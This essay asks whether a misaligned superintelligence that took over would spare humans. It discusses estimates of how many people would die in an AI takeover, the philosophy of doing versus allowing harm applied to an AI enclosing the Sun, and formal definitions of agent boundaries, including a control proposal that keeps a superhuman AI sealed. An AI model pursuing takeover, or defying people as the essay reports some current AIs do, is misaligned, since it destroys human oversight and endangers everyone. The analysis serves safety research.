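The critic thought that the AI in the first formula was the normal case, and that slight care would matter only if the AI had an extra feature such as diminishing returns. Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight care he meant a willingness to devote between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He found this natural because people care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Even fairly utilitarian people, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought this described humans better than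 AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to repeat whatever earned it reward.

On Greenblatt's definition, slight care is almost automatically enough for an AI to leave humans alone if nothing else prevents it. It is harder to say how often an AI would have that kind of care, and human examples can't establish this because people produce AI minds so differently from how human minds arise.

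An AI that cared slightly about humans might also never act on that care. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals would take few resources. An AI might have the same failing, though he considers this unlikely. Concern for safety could also outweigh its care for humans. An AI that gave a thousandth of its concern to human welfare might leave humans alone only if it was about 99.9% sure they couldn't wreck the things it cared about more.

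If faint preferences are common, some of them may be nasty. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. Christiano had explicitly set spite aside in his case for kindness, but elsewhere he acknowledged that a tiny preference against people would be just as decisive as one in their favour.

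### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die and there is a 25% chance of human extinction, which he defines as the takeover killing everyone within 300 years.

He begins with the danger that the AIs' industry makes the planet unlivable. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for reasons such as impatience or a race between AIs. That gives about a 70% chance that a small motive saves people (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He improves the odds slightly because the AIs might not want rapid industrial growth, or might care much more about keeping people alive, with a 30% chance that they would devote over a thousandth of their resources to it. That leaves about a 25% chance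 that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds a 4% chance that the AIs cause extinction because they actively want people dead or drastically altered, and about a 5% chance that the violence of the takeover itself causes it, which brings the total to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, mostly in the takeover or from industrial expansion. Overall, the expected share of people who die is about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

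The 85% covers two possible motives, trade and kindness. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his confidence that the AIs would have a motive to the possibility that distant civilisations would trade with them to keep humans alive, and 40% to the AIs' own care. He puts the chance that an AI would itself be kind enough to want people alive at a little over half. If we use 50% instead of 85%, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also counts people in shelters under a ruined sky as survivors, so the chance that humans would be left alone must be lower than the chance that they would live.

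John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. Averaging over both possibilities, he expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. Including futures without a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans go extinct or a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo.

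Levin doubts that billions of people could die just as a by-product of industry. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately to stop it. They might win early, but if they lost, the AI would have a strong reason to kill them all. For the AI to kill billions incidentally and then keep the rest alive, it would have to care enough to take power gently but too little to mind the deaths that followed. Levin compares this to plane crashes, which rarely kill about half of those on board. He also questions whether the AI would calculate at all. When present-day AIs defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

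His point about resistance is good and exposes a weakness in treating industrial expansion separately from the takeover. The comparison with plane crashes is looser, as he acknowledges, because an AI, unlike a falling plane, can choose how much force to use. Greenblatt found the example of human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population, moderately persuasive. A critic replied that coup leaders want living subjects, whereas an AI might not need any. Levin and Greenblatt both think the gap between their estimates should make little difference to what people do about AI now. Christiano takes a similar view of his own estimate. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at 50%, and says he would find the risk unacceptable at 10% too.

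## Is leaving others alone a stricter duty than helping them, and a cheaper one?

Most people think taking a neighbour's dinner is worse than refusing to cook them one. Humans who want a superintelligence to spare the Earth are asking to keep what they already have. If that view is right, those humans have a better claim than a stranger who wants $77 from Bernard Arnault.

Moral philosophers give two easily confused reasons for ranking the duty not to harm people above the duty to help them. Some hold that the duty not to harm is *stricter*, meaning that it takes more to justify breaking it. Others point out that it is *cheaper*, since leaving people alone usually takes no time or money. A duty can be strict without being cheap. Someone who has promised to sell a house for half its value has to go through with it, even at a large loss.

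### Sitting still

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith contrasted justice, which means not injuring others, with beneficence, which means doing them good. He wrote that people could often satisfy every rule of justice "by sitting still and doing nothing". He thought someone who did only this deserved little praise and could expect only that his neighbours would leave him alone in return.

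For Smith, a duty is strict if others may use force to make you keep it. Neighbours may use force to stop a robber and may punish him afterwards, but they may only blame, advise or persuade a man who won't relieve another's misery, even if he could do so very easily. Smith thought equals had no right to force kindness out of each other, but that governments could require some mutual help, such as by making parents support their children.

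He put justice first for two reasons. Merchants who feel no affection for each other can still sustain a society by trading, but a society whose members are always ready to injure each other will fall apart, and even robbers have to refrain from robbing one another. He also thought that losing what one has is worse than missing what one only expected, so he considered theft a worse crime than breach of contract.

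His argument about society works best among people of similar strength. A lord with a castle can rob his peasants for a lifetime without his society collapsing, and after a takeover nobody could force a superintelligence to do anything. The point about loss doesn't depend on who is stronger, because losing their grain hurts the peasants just as much whether or not they can fight back.

### Foot's paired cases

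The English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, judged how strict a duty is by what it takes to outweigh it. A *negative duty* is a duty to refrain from doing something to others, such as killing or robbing them, while a *positive duty* is a duty to do something for them, such as looking after one's children or aged parents. Foot counted charity as a positive duty, though she admitted that we owe it only in a loose sense.

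She asked why people judge certain similar choices so differently. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is executed for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, but the judge could frame an innocent man. Each could save five people by causing one death, yet we think the driver should steer towards the one workman, and we are appalled by the idea of framing an innocent man.

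Foot argues that the driver will injure someone whatever he does. His negative duties conflict, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, by contrast, could avoid injuring anyone. He could aid people only by injuring someone, and our duty to aid people is generally weaker than our duty not to injure them.

Foot found the same pattern in medicine. If one patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug and five others each need a fifth of it, she thinks the doctors should save the five, because they are only choosing whom to aid. But they may not kill a healthy person to get spare parts for several patients, because that would be injuring one person to aid others.

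The main rival explanation was the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it. The doctrine would distinguish the judge, who needs the innocent man to die, from the driver, who doesn't need anyone to die. Foot tested this explanation with a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but only if it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death would be purely a side effect, but Foot still thinks making the gas would be quite different from letting a patient die for lack of a drug.

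Soares describes an indifferent AI that would kill people as a by-product of its industry, without malice. On Foot's view, the lack of malice is not much of a defence. She mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and imagines gravediggers who spread the same oil to get more work. She counts both groups as murderers, even though the merchants did not want anybody to die.

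Foot did not claim that a negative duty always takes priority, and she left open whether one might injure a single person to save a great many. She also accepted that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, as when a parent lets a child starve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a harder problem that Judith Jarvis Thomson found for Foot's explanation. In Thomson's case, a bystander at a switch replaces the driver. A bystander who does nothing merely fails to save the five people the tram kills. Turning the tram means killing one person to save five, just as the judge would, but many people still think it permissible. Thomson later decided that it wasn't, arguing that since few of us would turn the tram on ourselves, we shouldn't turn it on a stranger.

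The bystander case shows that the moral difference between killing and letting die can be outweighed, but the difference may still matter. Frances Kamm imagines a version with five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equal, the bystander could decide by flipping a coin, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave the switch alone.

### Why should harming be harder to justify?

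James Rachels thought leaving others alone shouldn't be a stricter duty than helping them. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought neither man behaved better than the other. Warren Quinn replied by distinguishing how hard an act is to justify from how much blame it deserves when it is unjustified. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is no better than a burglary. Similarly, two men with the same murderous motive can be equally wicked even if killing is generally harder to justify than letting someone die.

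Quinn also tried to explain why it takes more. If others are permitted to kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he has no real say over what happens to his body. It belongs to the community, and he keeps it only as long as nobody else has a better use for it.

This argument matters a great deal when one party is much more capable than the other, because a superintelligence could find a more productive use for almost anything humans have. If we had a claim to our bodies and homes only because we made the best use of them, we would lose that claim once someone else could use them better.

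Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn hasn't shown why negative rights should come first, since one could also give people a say by protecting the upper half of the body and not the lower half. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of *imposition*, which happens when one person's behaviour or needs intrude on what properly belongs to another. For my body to be mine, others must not be free to damage it whenever it suits them, and I must not have to use it to help them whenever they are in need. So owning anything requires both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

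Woollard's answer explains why the rule and the freedom go together. But it also makes the strictness of the duty depend on what belongs to whom, which has to be settled first.

### A limit or a target

Someone who cares about negative duties might try to keep them, or to get as many people as possible to keep them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued for keeping them oneself. He treated rights as *side constraints*, limits on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer rights violated overall.

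In a case from Foot's essay, a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one. You should do as the tyrant asks if your goal is to minimise torture, but refuse if the ban on torture is a side constraint. Nozick's reason for such constraints was that each person has only one life, and no larger being exists who gains when we sacrifice one person for the rest. He left open whether a constraint may be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

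Non-interference is a side constraint, which means it applies only to what the agent itself does. The agent loses only what it would have gained from the acts it gives up. A goal of minimising all interference with humans would demand much more. Humans interfere with each other every day, so an agent with that goal would never run out of work and might end up watching every household on Earth.

### The argument from cost

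The claim that restraint is cheaper than help also supports an argument about who can owe what to whom:

1. A person can refrain from harming everyone at once.
2. Helping people uses up time and goods, so helping some leaves less for others.
3. Nobody has a duty that they cannot fulfil.
4. Therefore everyone can owe restraint to everybody, but nobody can owe help to everybody who needs it.

Richard Trammell made a version of this argument in 1975. He called the difference "dischargeability", because a person can completely discharge a duty not to kill anyone but not a duty to save everyone in need.

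Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), accepted this but denied that it made the duty to help any weaker. He imagined a man with a spare sandwich who lets a starving child die in the same room. The man couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that he can't feed every hungry child. Our duty to save covers fewer people than our duty not to kill, but it may be just as strict toward those we can save.

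This seems right but incomplete. We can owe an easy duty to more people, but being easy doesn't by itself make a duty harder to override. Jonathan Bennett, however, thought that the difference in effort also explained most of the apparent strictness. It is usually easy to avoid killing people and often burdensome to save them, and we rightly blame people more for harms they could easily have avoided. When the two are equally difficult, Bennett saw no remaining moral difference.

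Trammell compared two cases in which a stranger's survival costs you $1,000. In the first, a thief will steal the money from you unless you shoot the stranger. In the second, the stranger will die unless you give the money. Shooting the stranger to keep your money seems much worse than refusing to give it. Rachels shared this intuition but distrusted it, because in both cases you keep the money and a stranger dies. But his comparison leaves out that only the stranger you shoot would have lived if you hadn't been there.

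Rachels suspected that self-interest explains why people in rich countries think killing is so much worse than letting die. They can live well without killing anyone, and a rule against killing protects them. A strict duty to save the starving would make them give up their luxuries, and they would gain little from it because they aren't starving. He may well be right, but the rule against killing doesn't benefit only the rich, since poor people also have a good deal to fear from robbers and armies.

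### Is restraint free?

Even for ordinary people, refraining from harm can take effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that throwing a drowning person a life preserver is easy, while not killing someone who has treated you appallingly may be much harder. If the brakes of your light car fail, you may have to cling to a tree to keep it from rolling into a pedestrian. Foot's tram driver can't avoid injuring people.

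Henry Shue raised a more systematic objection in *Basic Rights* (1980). He argued that every basic right gives rise to three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who have already lost it. Nobody has physical security without police, courts and the taxes that pay for them, even though people usually think of it as a negative right. The right to subsistence, usually thought of as positive, sometimes requires only restraint. Shue described a landowner who grows the beans that a village lives on and then signs a contract to grow flowers for export. Food becomes scarcer and more expensive, and the poorest families go hungry. They needed the landowner not to sign that contract more than they needed a gift.

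Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein took the point about expense further in *The Cost of Rights* (1999). A property right would be worth little without courts to settle disputes, police to catch thieves and firefighters to put out fires. Since taxpayers fund all of these, Holmes and Sunstein concluded that every legal right is a positive one.

These arguments show that a state can't secure negative rights for free. They are weaker against the premise that a person can refrain from harming everyone at once. The public pays for locks and police because some people steal, and a person who refrains from stealing adds nothing to that expense.

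For the same reason, the resources needed to leave humans alone depend on how many powerful agents there are. If one superintelligence controls everything, it can leave humans alone without having to police anyone else. If there are several, one that merely refrains from interfering with the Earth leaves humans exposed to the others. Someone would have to take on Shue's duty to protect, which is a positive duty and requires resources.

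### Does help have to be expensive?

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued against the idea that helping strangers is optional. He argued that if you walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in and help, even though you will muddy your clothes. More generally, if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He also defended a more demanding version, on which we should keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something as important as what it would prevent.

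Singer was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would take about £464 million, and the world had given £65 million. He rejected the suggestion that each person should give only a fair share, say £5. That would be enough if everyone gave it, but not everyone does, so a person who gives more will save people who would otherwise go without. He thought it made no moral difference that the refugees were thousands of miles away.

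Singer argues that even if aid uses up goods, this doesn't excuse us from giving it when we would hardly notice the loss. Help also doesn't always use things up. A chemist who publishes the recipe for a medicine helps everyone who can make it, and helping one reader leaves no less for the next.

A duty to help can be universal without being a duty to rescue everybody. "Help anyone you can, until you have given a tenth of your income" is a duty that everyone with an income can fulfil. In a reply printed just after Foot's essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested another way we might owe something to everyone in need. She saw nothing wrong in giving the whole supply of a scarce drug to one patient who needed all of it, rather than to five others who each needed less. The five could not say that the doctor owed it to them. But if the doctor left the drug in the cupboard, all six would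 have a complaint, because the drug was there for people who needed it and none of them received it.

So the argument that helping demands more of us than leaving people alone rules out a duty to rescue everyone from everything, which few people believe in, but it doesn't justify refusing easy rescues. An agent that could end a famine as easily as we could hand over a sandwich would need some other reason for not doing it.

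### Restraint gets dearer with reach

Smith's neighbour could be just by sitting still because he had little power to harm anyone except by assault or arson. John Locke relied on a similar fact about scale in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Nobody can feel injured, he thought, when another man takes a long drink from a river and leaves a whole river of the same water behind. This reasoning fails for a man with a dam, because he could take the river away from everyone downstream. He has to consider them before he takes water, which the drinker didn't need to do.

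As an agent's reach grows, more of its plans affect other people, so a rule against harming them forbids more of what it wants to do. A power company has to pay for filters to keep its smoke from harming people in the next valley, while a household's wood fire is too small to trouble them.

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) trace the distant effects of small acts. If you drive to the supermarket, you briefly delay other drivers. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm reaches the egg. So a different person may be born, and everything that person does will be partly a result of your drive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred drivers born this way will be in a fatal crash.

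Your drive will also prevent deaths, since some dangerous drivers will never be born. But if harming people counts for more than benefiting them, the lives saved don't make up for the lives lost. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to being paid a dollar to roll magic dice that will either kill someone or save someone. Most people who believe in a strict duty not to harm would refuse to roll. By the same logic, they should stay at home and do as little as possible.

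MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd, and suggest that people who believe in such a duty can best avoid the conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charlotte Unruh offers a less demanding solution. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm. As far as anyone can tell, the distant effects of a trip to the shops don't put any particular person in greater danger.

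Unruh's reply works well for people, who can't see far ahead, but it would excuse less in an agent that could. The better an agent predicts the results of its acts, the more often it will know whom an act endangers, and the fewer harms it can attribute to chance. A superintelligence would therefore have to refrain from more acts than we do, both because it could do more and because it would know more about the results.

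A hermit gives up little by leaving others alone, because he can hardly affect anyone. An AI whose industry is confined to the Earth gives up the most, as a share of what it has, because almost any large project will heat, darken or displace somebody. Once the AI can reach other stars, that share falls again, because most of what it wants lies where nobody lives.

### The darkened Earth

Suppose an AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell and leaves no gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. It never touches the planet or anyone on it. The Earth keeps losing heat to space, but sunlight no longer replaces it, so the crops die and the seas begin to freeze. Has the AI killed the people on Earth, or has it only stopped them from enjoying a benefit?

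There is a reasonable case for the milder description, that the AI merely allows the Earth to cool. The AI collected energy from a star before that energy reached anyone, and the cold that kills people comes from a process that was already under way. Foot held that an agent who removes an obstacle to harm, and so lets a train of events continue, *enables* the harm, and she classed enabling as a way of allowing. On the usual reading of her view, this is what the AI does.

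But the same reading gives strange results elsewhere. Jeff McMahan examined cases of this sort in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), and Woollard describes them in detail in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a free-standing net below. Although the enemy and the firefighter in these cases both remove the same net, an enemy who pulls it away kills the jumper, while the firefighter who moves it to another building to catch two other people only lets the jumper die.

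McMahan's explanation is that the firefighter stopped partway through giving aid. He proposed that removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more from that person to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, it counts as doing harm. The table applies his test to several cases, including two that involve the Sun.

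| Case | Did the agent provide the protection? | Would it last without the agent? | Was it already working? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter moves the net | Yes | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| Enemy pulls the net away | No | Yes | No | Does harm |
| Doctor unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others | Yes | No | Yes | Allows harm |
| AI blocks the Sun | No | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
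| AI switches off a lamp with which it has been lighting the Earth | Yes | No | Yes | Allows harm |

An AI that blocked the Sun would clearly be doing harm by this test, because it did not provide the sunlight, which kept people alive before AIs existed and would have continued to do so without the AI's help. Kamm thinks letting someone die can be easier to justify partly because the victim loses only a life that depended on the agent's help. Her account gives the same answer here, since people did not depend on the AI for sunlight.

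Even if the AI has to keep steering the parts of its shell to hold a gap open, it isn't helping, since the gap takes work only because the AI built the shell. Similarly, a man who parks a lorry across a neighbour's drive and then has to move it twice a day isn't doing the neighbour a favour.

The lamp case is harder. An AI could enclose the Sun, light the Earth artificially for ten years so that nobody suffered, and then switch off the lamp. By itself, switching off the lamp resembles a doctor unplugging a life-support machine, and McMahan's test classes it as merely allowing harm. But an agent shouldn't be able to turn a killing into a withdrawal of aid by adding a step. The lamp only replaced what the AI had taken, so the AI owed people the light from the start. This answer depends on who was entitled to the sunlight before the AI enclosed the Sun.

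Woollard's own cases support the same conclusion. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from a fire. Woollard thinks the man may take back his own net even though a stranger will die as a result, but may not take the net if it belongs to the stranger. His motive is the same in both cases, and only the ownership of the net differs.

Laws differ on whether property owners have a right to light. In England, the owner of a building that has had light through its windows for twenty years can acquire a right to keep it. In 1959 a Florida appeals court let the Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach build a tower that shaded the pool of a neighbouring hotel, and held that the neighbour had no right to the sunshine. But the neighbour could still do business with a shaded pool, and nobody's life depended on the ruling.

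Even someone who thinks that nobody owns the Sun can object to the shell. Locke allowed people to take things from nature only where they left enough, and as good, for others. Nozick, who defended very strong property rights, kept a version of this condition, under which nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for the water. An AI that takes all the sunlight has done much the same thing to everyone on Earth. By this standard, it would have to leave the half a billionth or so of the Sun's output that falls on the Earth, but it could fairly claim the rest, which no human uses.

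Someone who rejects these ideas about entitlement could say that the light should go wherever it does the most good. Quinn's worry then applies, because a superintelligence might do more good with the light than eight billion people could, and on this view those people would have no grounds for complaint if they froze. Readers who find that intolerable already believe that people have some prior claim to sunlight, even if they can't say where it comes from.

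McMahan himself raises the strongest doubt about this exercise. At the end of his paper, he found it hard to believe that how an agent brings about a death could matter more than the life that is lost. It seems even stranger to make the verdict depend on who provided a net when all of humanity is at stake.

When an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, it doesn't matter whether darkening the Earth counts as a harm or as withholding a benefit. The duty not to harm forbids it if it is a harm, and even if it only withholds a benefit, it is far worse than walking past the child in Singer's pond to keep one's clothes clean. The classification matters when the AI would give up a lot, as it might if sparing the Earth meant losing a sixth of the universe to a rival. If sunlight is a gift, the AI could plead that it has better uses for so much, and on Singer's milder principle the plea might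 even succeed. If the light already belongs to the people living under it, the AI has no more right to take it than the man has to take a stranger's net to save Violet, however much either stands to lose.

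## How can the boundary around a person or a people be defined?

An AI that meant to take nothing from people would first have to know what is theirs. We also need to know this to apply Woollard's account of the duty not to harm, or to assess the case of the darkened Earth. People usually settle what belongs to whom by law, by custom or by asking the owner, but an AI might not care about any of these. Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what agents are, have looked for an answer that would mean the same thing to any observer. They try to define the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings by tracing how each affects the other.

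Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, lists six boundaries: a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. A boundary in this sense is a physical or cognitive layer, not just a rule or a custom, and its existence doesn't depend entirely on the judgement of whoever lives behind it. Critch writes about living systems rather than agents to include a person who isn't pursuing any goal, or a country whose government is divided.

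In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch argues that boundaries have a more objective meaning than preferences, because an observer can define them by measuring flows of information. If so, an AI could stay outside people's boundaries without having to decide which of their wants count, a difficulty that Soares raised about kindness. Critch also suspects that many kinds of living system would develop norms of respecting boundaries, since very different minds could agree on what such norms mean. He calls this speculation, but thinks there may be a theorem behind it.

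The claim that boundaries are easier to observe than preferences is convincing for skin but less so for fences. From the air, the fence around a large farm and the fence around a prison camp can look similar. To know whether a fence protects the people inside, you have to find out whether they want it there.

### Markov blankets

Most attempts at a definition start from the *Markov blanket*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about networks of probabilities. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If z is the state of the inside, s the state of the outside and b the state of the blanket, then:

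p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

Here p(z | b) is the probability that the inside is in state z when the blanket is in state b. The equation is equivalent to p(z | s, b) = p(z | b), so someone who already knows b can't predict the inside any better by learning the outside state s.

Suppose a monastery has a single gate, where a porter writes down every letter, sack of flour and visitor that passes through. If you have read the porter's whole book, news from the nearby villages tells you nothing more about what the monks are doing. This isn't true if you have read only today's page. If a fever came in through the gate last week, both the monastery and the villages may have it now, so news of one is evidence about the other even though today's page is blank.

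*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) makes the same point more generally. In a system that changes over time, the whole history of the boundary separates inside from outside, but its state at one moment usually doesn't. This is easy to miss because the intuition behind Markov blankets comes from networks without loops or time, as *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) notes. A living body and its surroundings, however, repeatedly affect each other.

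### An inside, an outside and two layers between

Critch's definition of a living system has four parts. It is a part of the world; it has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else; the boundary has one set of features that carry influence outwards and another that carry it inwards; and the boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this whole arrangement going. To put this into mathematics, Critch divides the state of the world at each time t into four variables:

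- Vₜ, the *viscera*, is the state of the inside.
- Aₜ, the *active boundary*, covers the features that the inside mostly controls, such as a speaking mouth or a moving hand.
- Pₜ, the *passive boundary*, covers the features that the surroundings mostly control, such as the pattern of light on the retina.
- Eₜ, the *environment*, is everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect the inside only by way of P, and the inside can affect the environment only by way of A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with *conditional mutual information*. The quantity I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that you learn about X by finding out Y, on average, if you already know Z. The two leaks are:

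Infiltration = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Agg stands for a way of combining the results for different times, such as taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is outside influence that gets in without passing through the senses. Exfiltration is information that gets out without passing through the person's actions. A machine that read thoughts directly from the brain would cause exfiltration, but someone listening to what the person said aloud would not.

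Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". Direction matters because the plain definition is symmetrical, so if B separates Z from S, it also separates S from Z. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, praised the essay highly but doubted that every boundary divides into active and passive features. In a handshake, for example, the pressure on your palm depends on both people. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit among contributors.

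In the last part of the definition, Critch describes a living system by a *decision rule*, which takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. A living system survives for as long as its rule continues to describe it reasonably well, which also requires hospitable enough surroundings. An AI that darkened the Earth by taking all the sunlight might cause no infiltration, because cold reaches people through their skin, but people would soon die and the rule would no longer describe them.

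### One bit in a brain

Suppose an AI tosses a fair coin and sends the result by radio to an implant, which stores it in a person's brain. The signal arrives within a single time step, so the eyes and skin never register it. The toss is independent of the person's earlier state, so its result gives one bit of information about the brain's next state that V, A and P don't provide. The infiltration is therefore 1 bit.

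If the implant stores the wrong result 10% of the time, the toss is a less reliable guide to what is in the brain, and the infiltration falls to:

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Now suppose the AI shows the result on a screen instead. The image reaches the eyes first, where it becomes part of P. By the time the brain changes, P already contains the result, so knowing what the AI chose adds no information. The infiltration is therefore zero whatever the screen shows, whether a weather forecast or a message so persuasive that the viewer abandons her family.

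| What the AI does | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin; the implant stores the result correctly | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin; the implant is wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a coin; the implant always stores the opposite | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin; the implant is wrong half the time | 0 bits |
| Always sends "heads"; the implant stores it correctly | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin and shows the result on a screen | 0 bits |

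An implant that reports a coin toss to the brain but is wrong half the time writes random noise there. The infiltration is zero because the noise is independent of the toss, but the person might well prefer a reliable implant. Infiltration measures how far outside events determine what happens inside, not how much damage is done.

A deeper problem is that mutual information depends on variation, so a constant influence, such as the implant that always receives "heads", doesn't count. By this measure, an AI that was certain to drug everybody would cause no infiltration if it bypassed the senses in exactly the same way in every possible history. Critch defines the measure relative to a probability distribution over histories of the world, and somebody has to choose that distribution. If it includes histories in which the AI sends "tails", the implant's signal counts as infiltration again.

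A better test would compare what happened with what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A person who learned that their thermostat's dial now worked backwards would turn it the other way, while a falling rock would keep falling whatever it was about to hit. This kind of test detects the constant drug, because people would have been different without it. But running it directly means interfering with people to see how they respond, so an AI that leaves them alone would have to rely on what it can infer from watching.

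### Seconds, averages and decimal places

The length of a time step, which Critch thought could wait for later work, changes the measured infiltration in simple cases such as a stabbing. If each step lasts a second, the knife can go from the air to the heart within one step, and the infiltration is large. If each step lasts a millionth of a second, the blade is always in the skin before it is anywhere deeper. A complete description of the skin then includes the blade, so knowing about the rest of the world adds almost nothing to a prediction of what happens inside the body. The measured infiltration is close to zero, even though the stabbing is equally fatal. The stabbing would still violate the requirement that the decision rule keep working, which suggests that this requirement protects people more than the count of bits does.

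The choice of Agg matters too. If an AI writes one bit into someone's brain in a year of one-second steps, the maximum infiltration is 1 bit, but the average is about 0.00000003 bits per step. A limit on the average would let the AI do something drastic as long as it did so rarely.

Another difficulty arises when the variables are continuous, as position and temperature seem to be. In *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025), Bian and Bollt proved that conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite for a wide class of systems in which one continuous quantity is completely determined by two others. If the world works like this, both the Moon's slight pull on a person's organs and brain surgery could count as infinite infiltration. Bian and Bollt propose rounding the quantities so that flows of information can be compared. The comparison then also depends on how coarsely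 the measurer chooses to round.

### A minimum standard of safety

Some researchers want to use boundaries to define what an AI must not do. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, observes that a bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, and that a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. He suggests that much of what people mean by safety might consist of preserving such membranes. Someone whose membrane is intact stays alive and controls what is inside it, but is not guaranteed anything good from outside it. Lakin calls this "bare minimum safety", and it is very close to non-interference.

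David "davidad" Dalrymple has made boundaries part of a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture. People would keep a superhuman AI in a sealed environment and ask it only for plans for limited tasks within a limited time. They would accept a plan only if they could verify that it met certain safety criteria, including respect for the natural boundaries of humans. Lakin and davidad (2024) put the British government's funding for the proposal at about £50 million over three years in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*.

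The plan rests on what davidad calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, which holds that people can write a list of understandable things to avoid that is feasible to follow and would very probably keep humanity safe. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) collects davidad's statements on the subject, including one that proposes the goal "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He considers this far less ambitious than teaching an AI human values. An AI following it could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the person's Markov blanket.

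In Davidad's plan, people use the boundary to test an AI they still control, and the AI doesn't need to value humans at all. The test would not restrain an AI that had already taken over, but an AI that cared slightly about people could still use the boundary to decide where to stop.

He also defines crossing a boundary, or *piercing* it, in a way that avoids the trouble with the knife. He compares a simplified model of a person, in which the world affects the person only through ordinary perception, with a second model that has the same variables but allows anything outside to affect anything inside. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the act. A stabbing does this however short the time steps are, because the simplified model doesn't include the effect of a blade on the heart.

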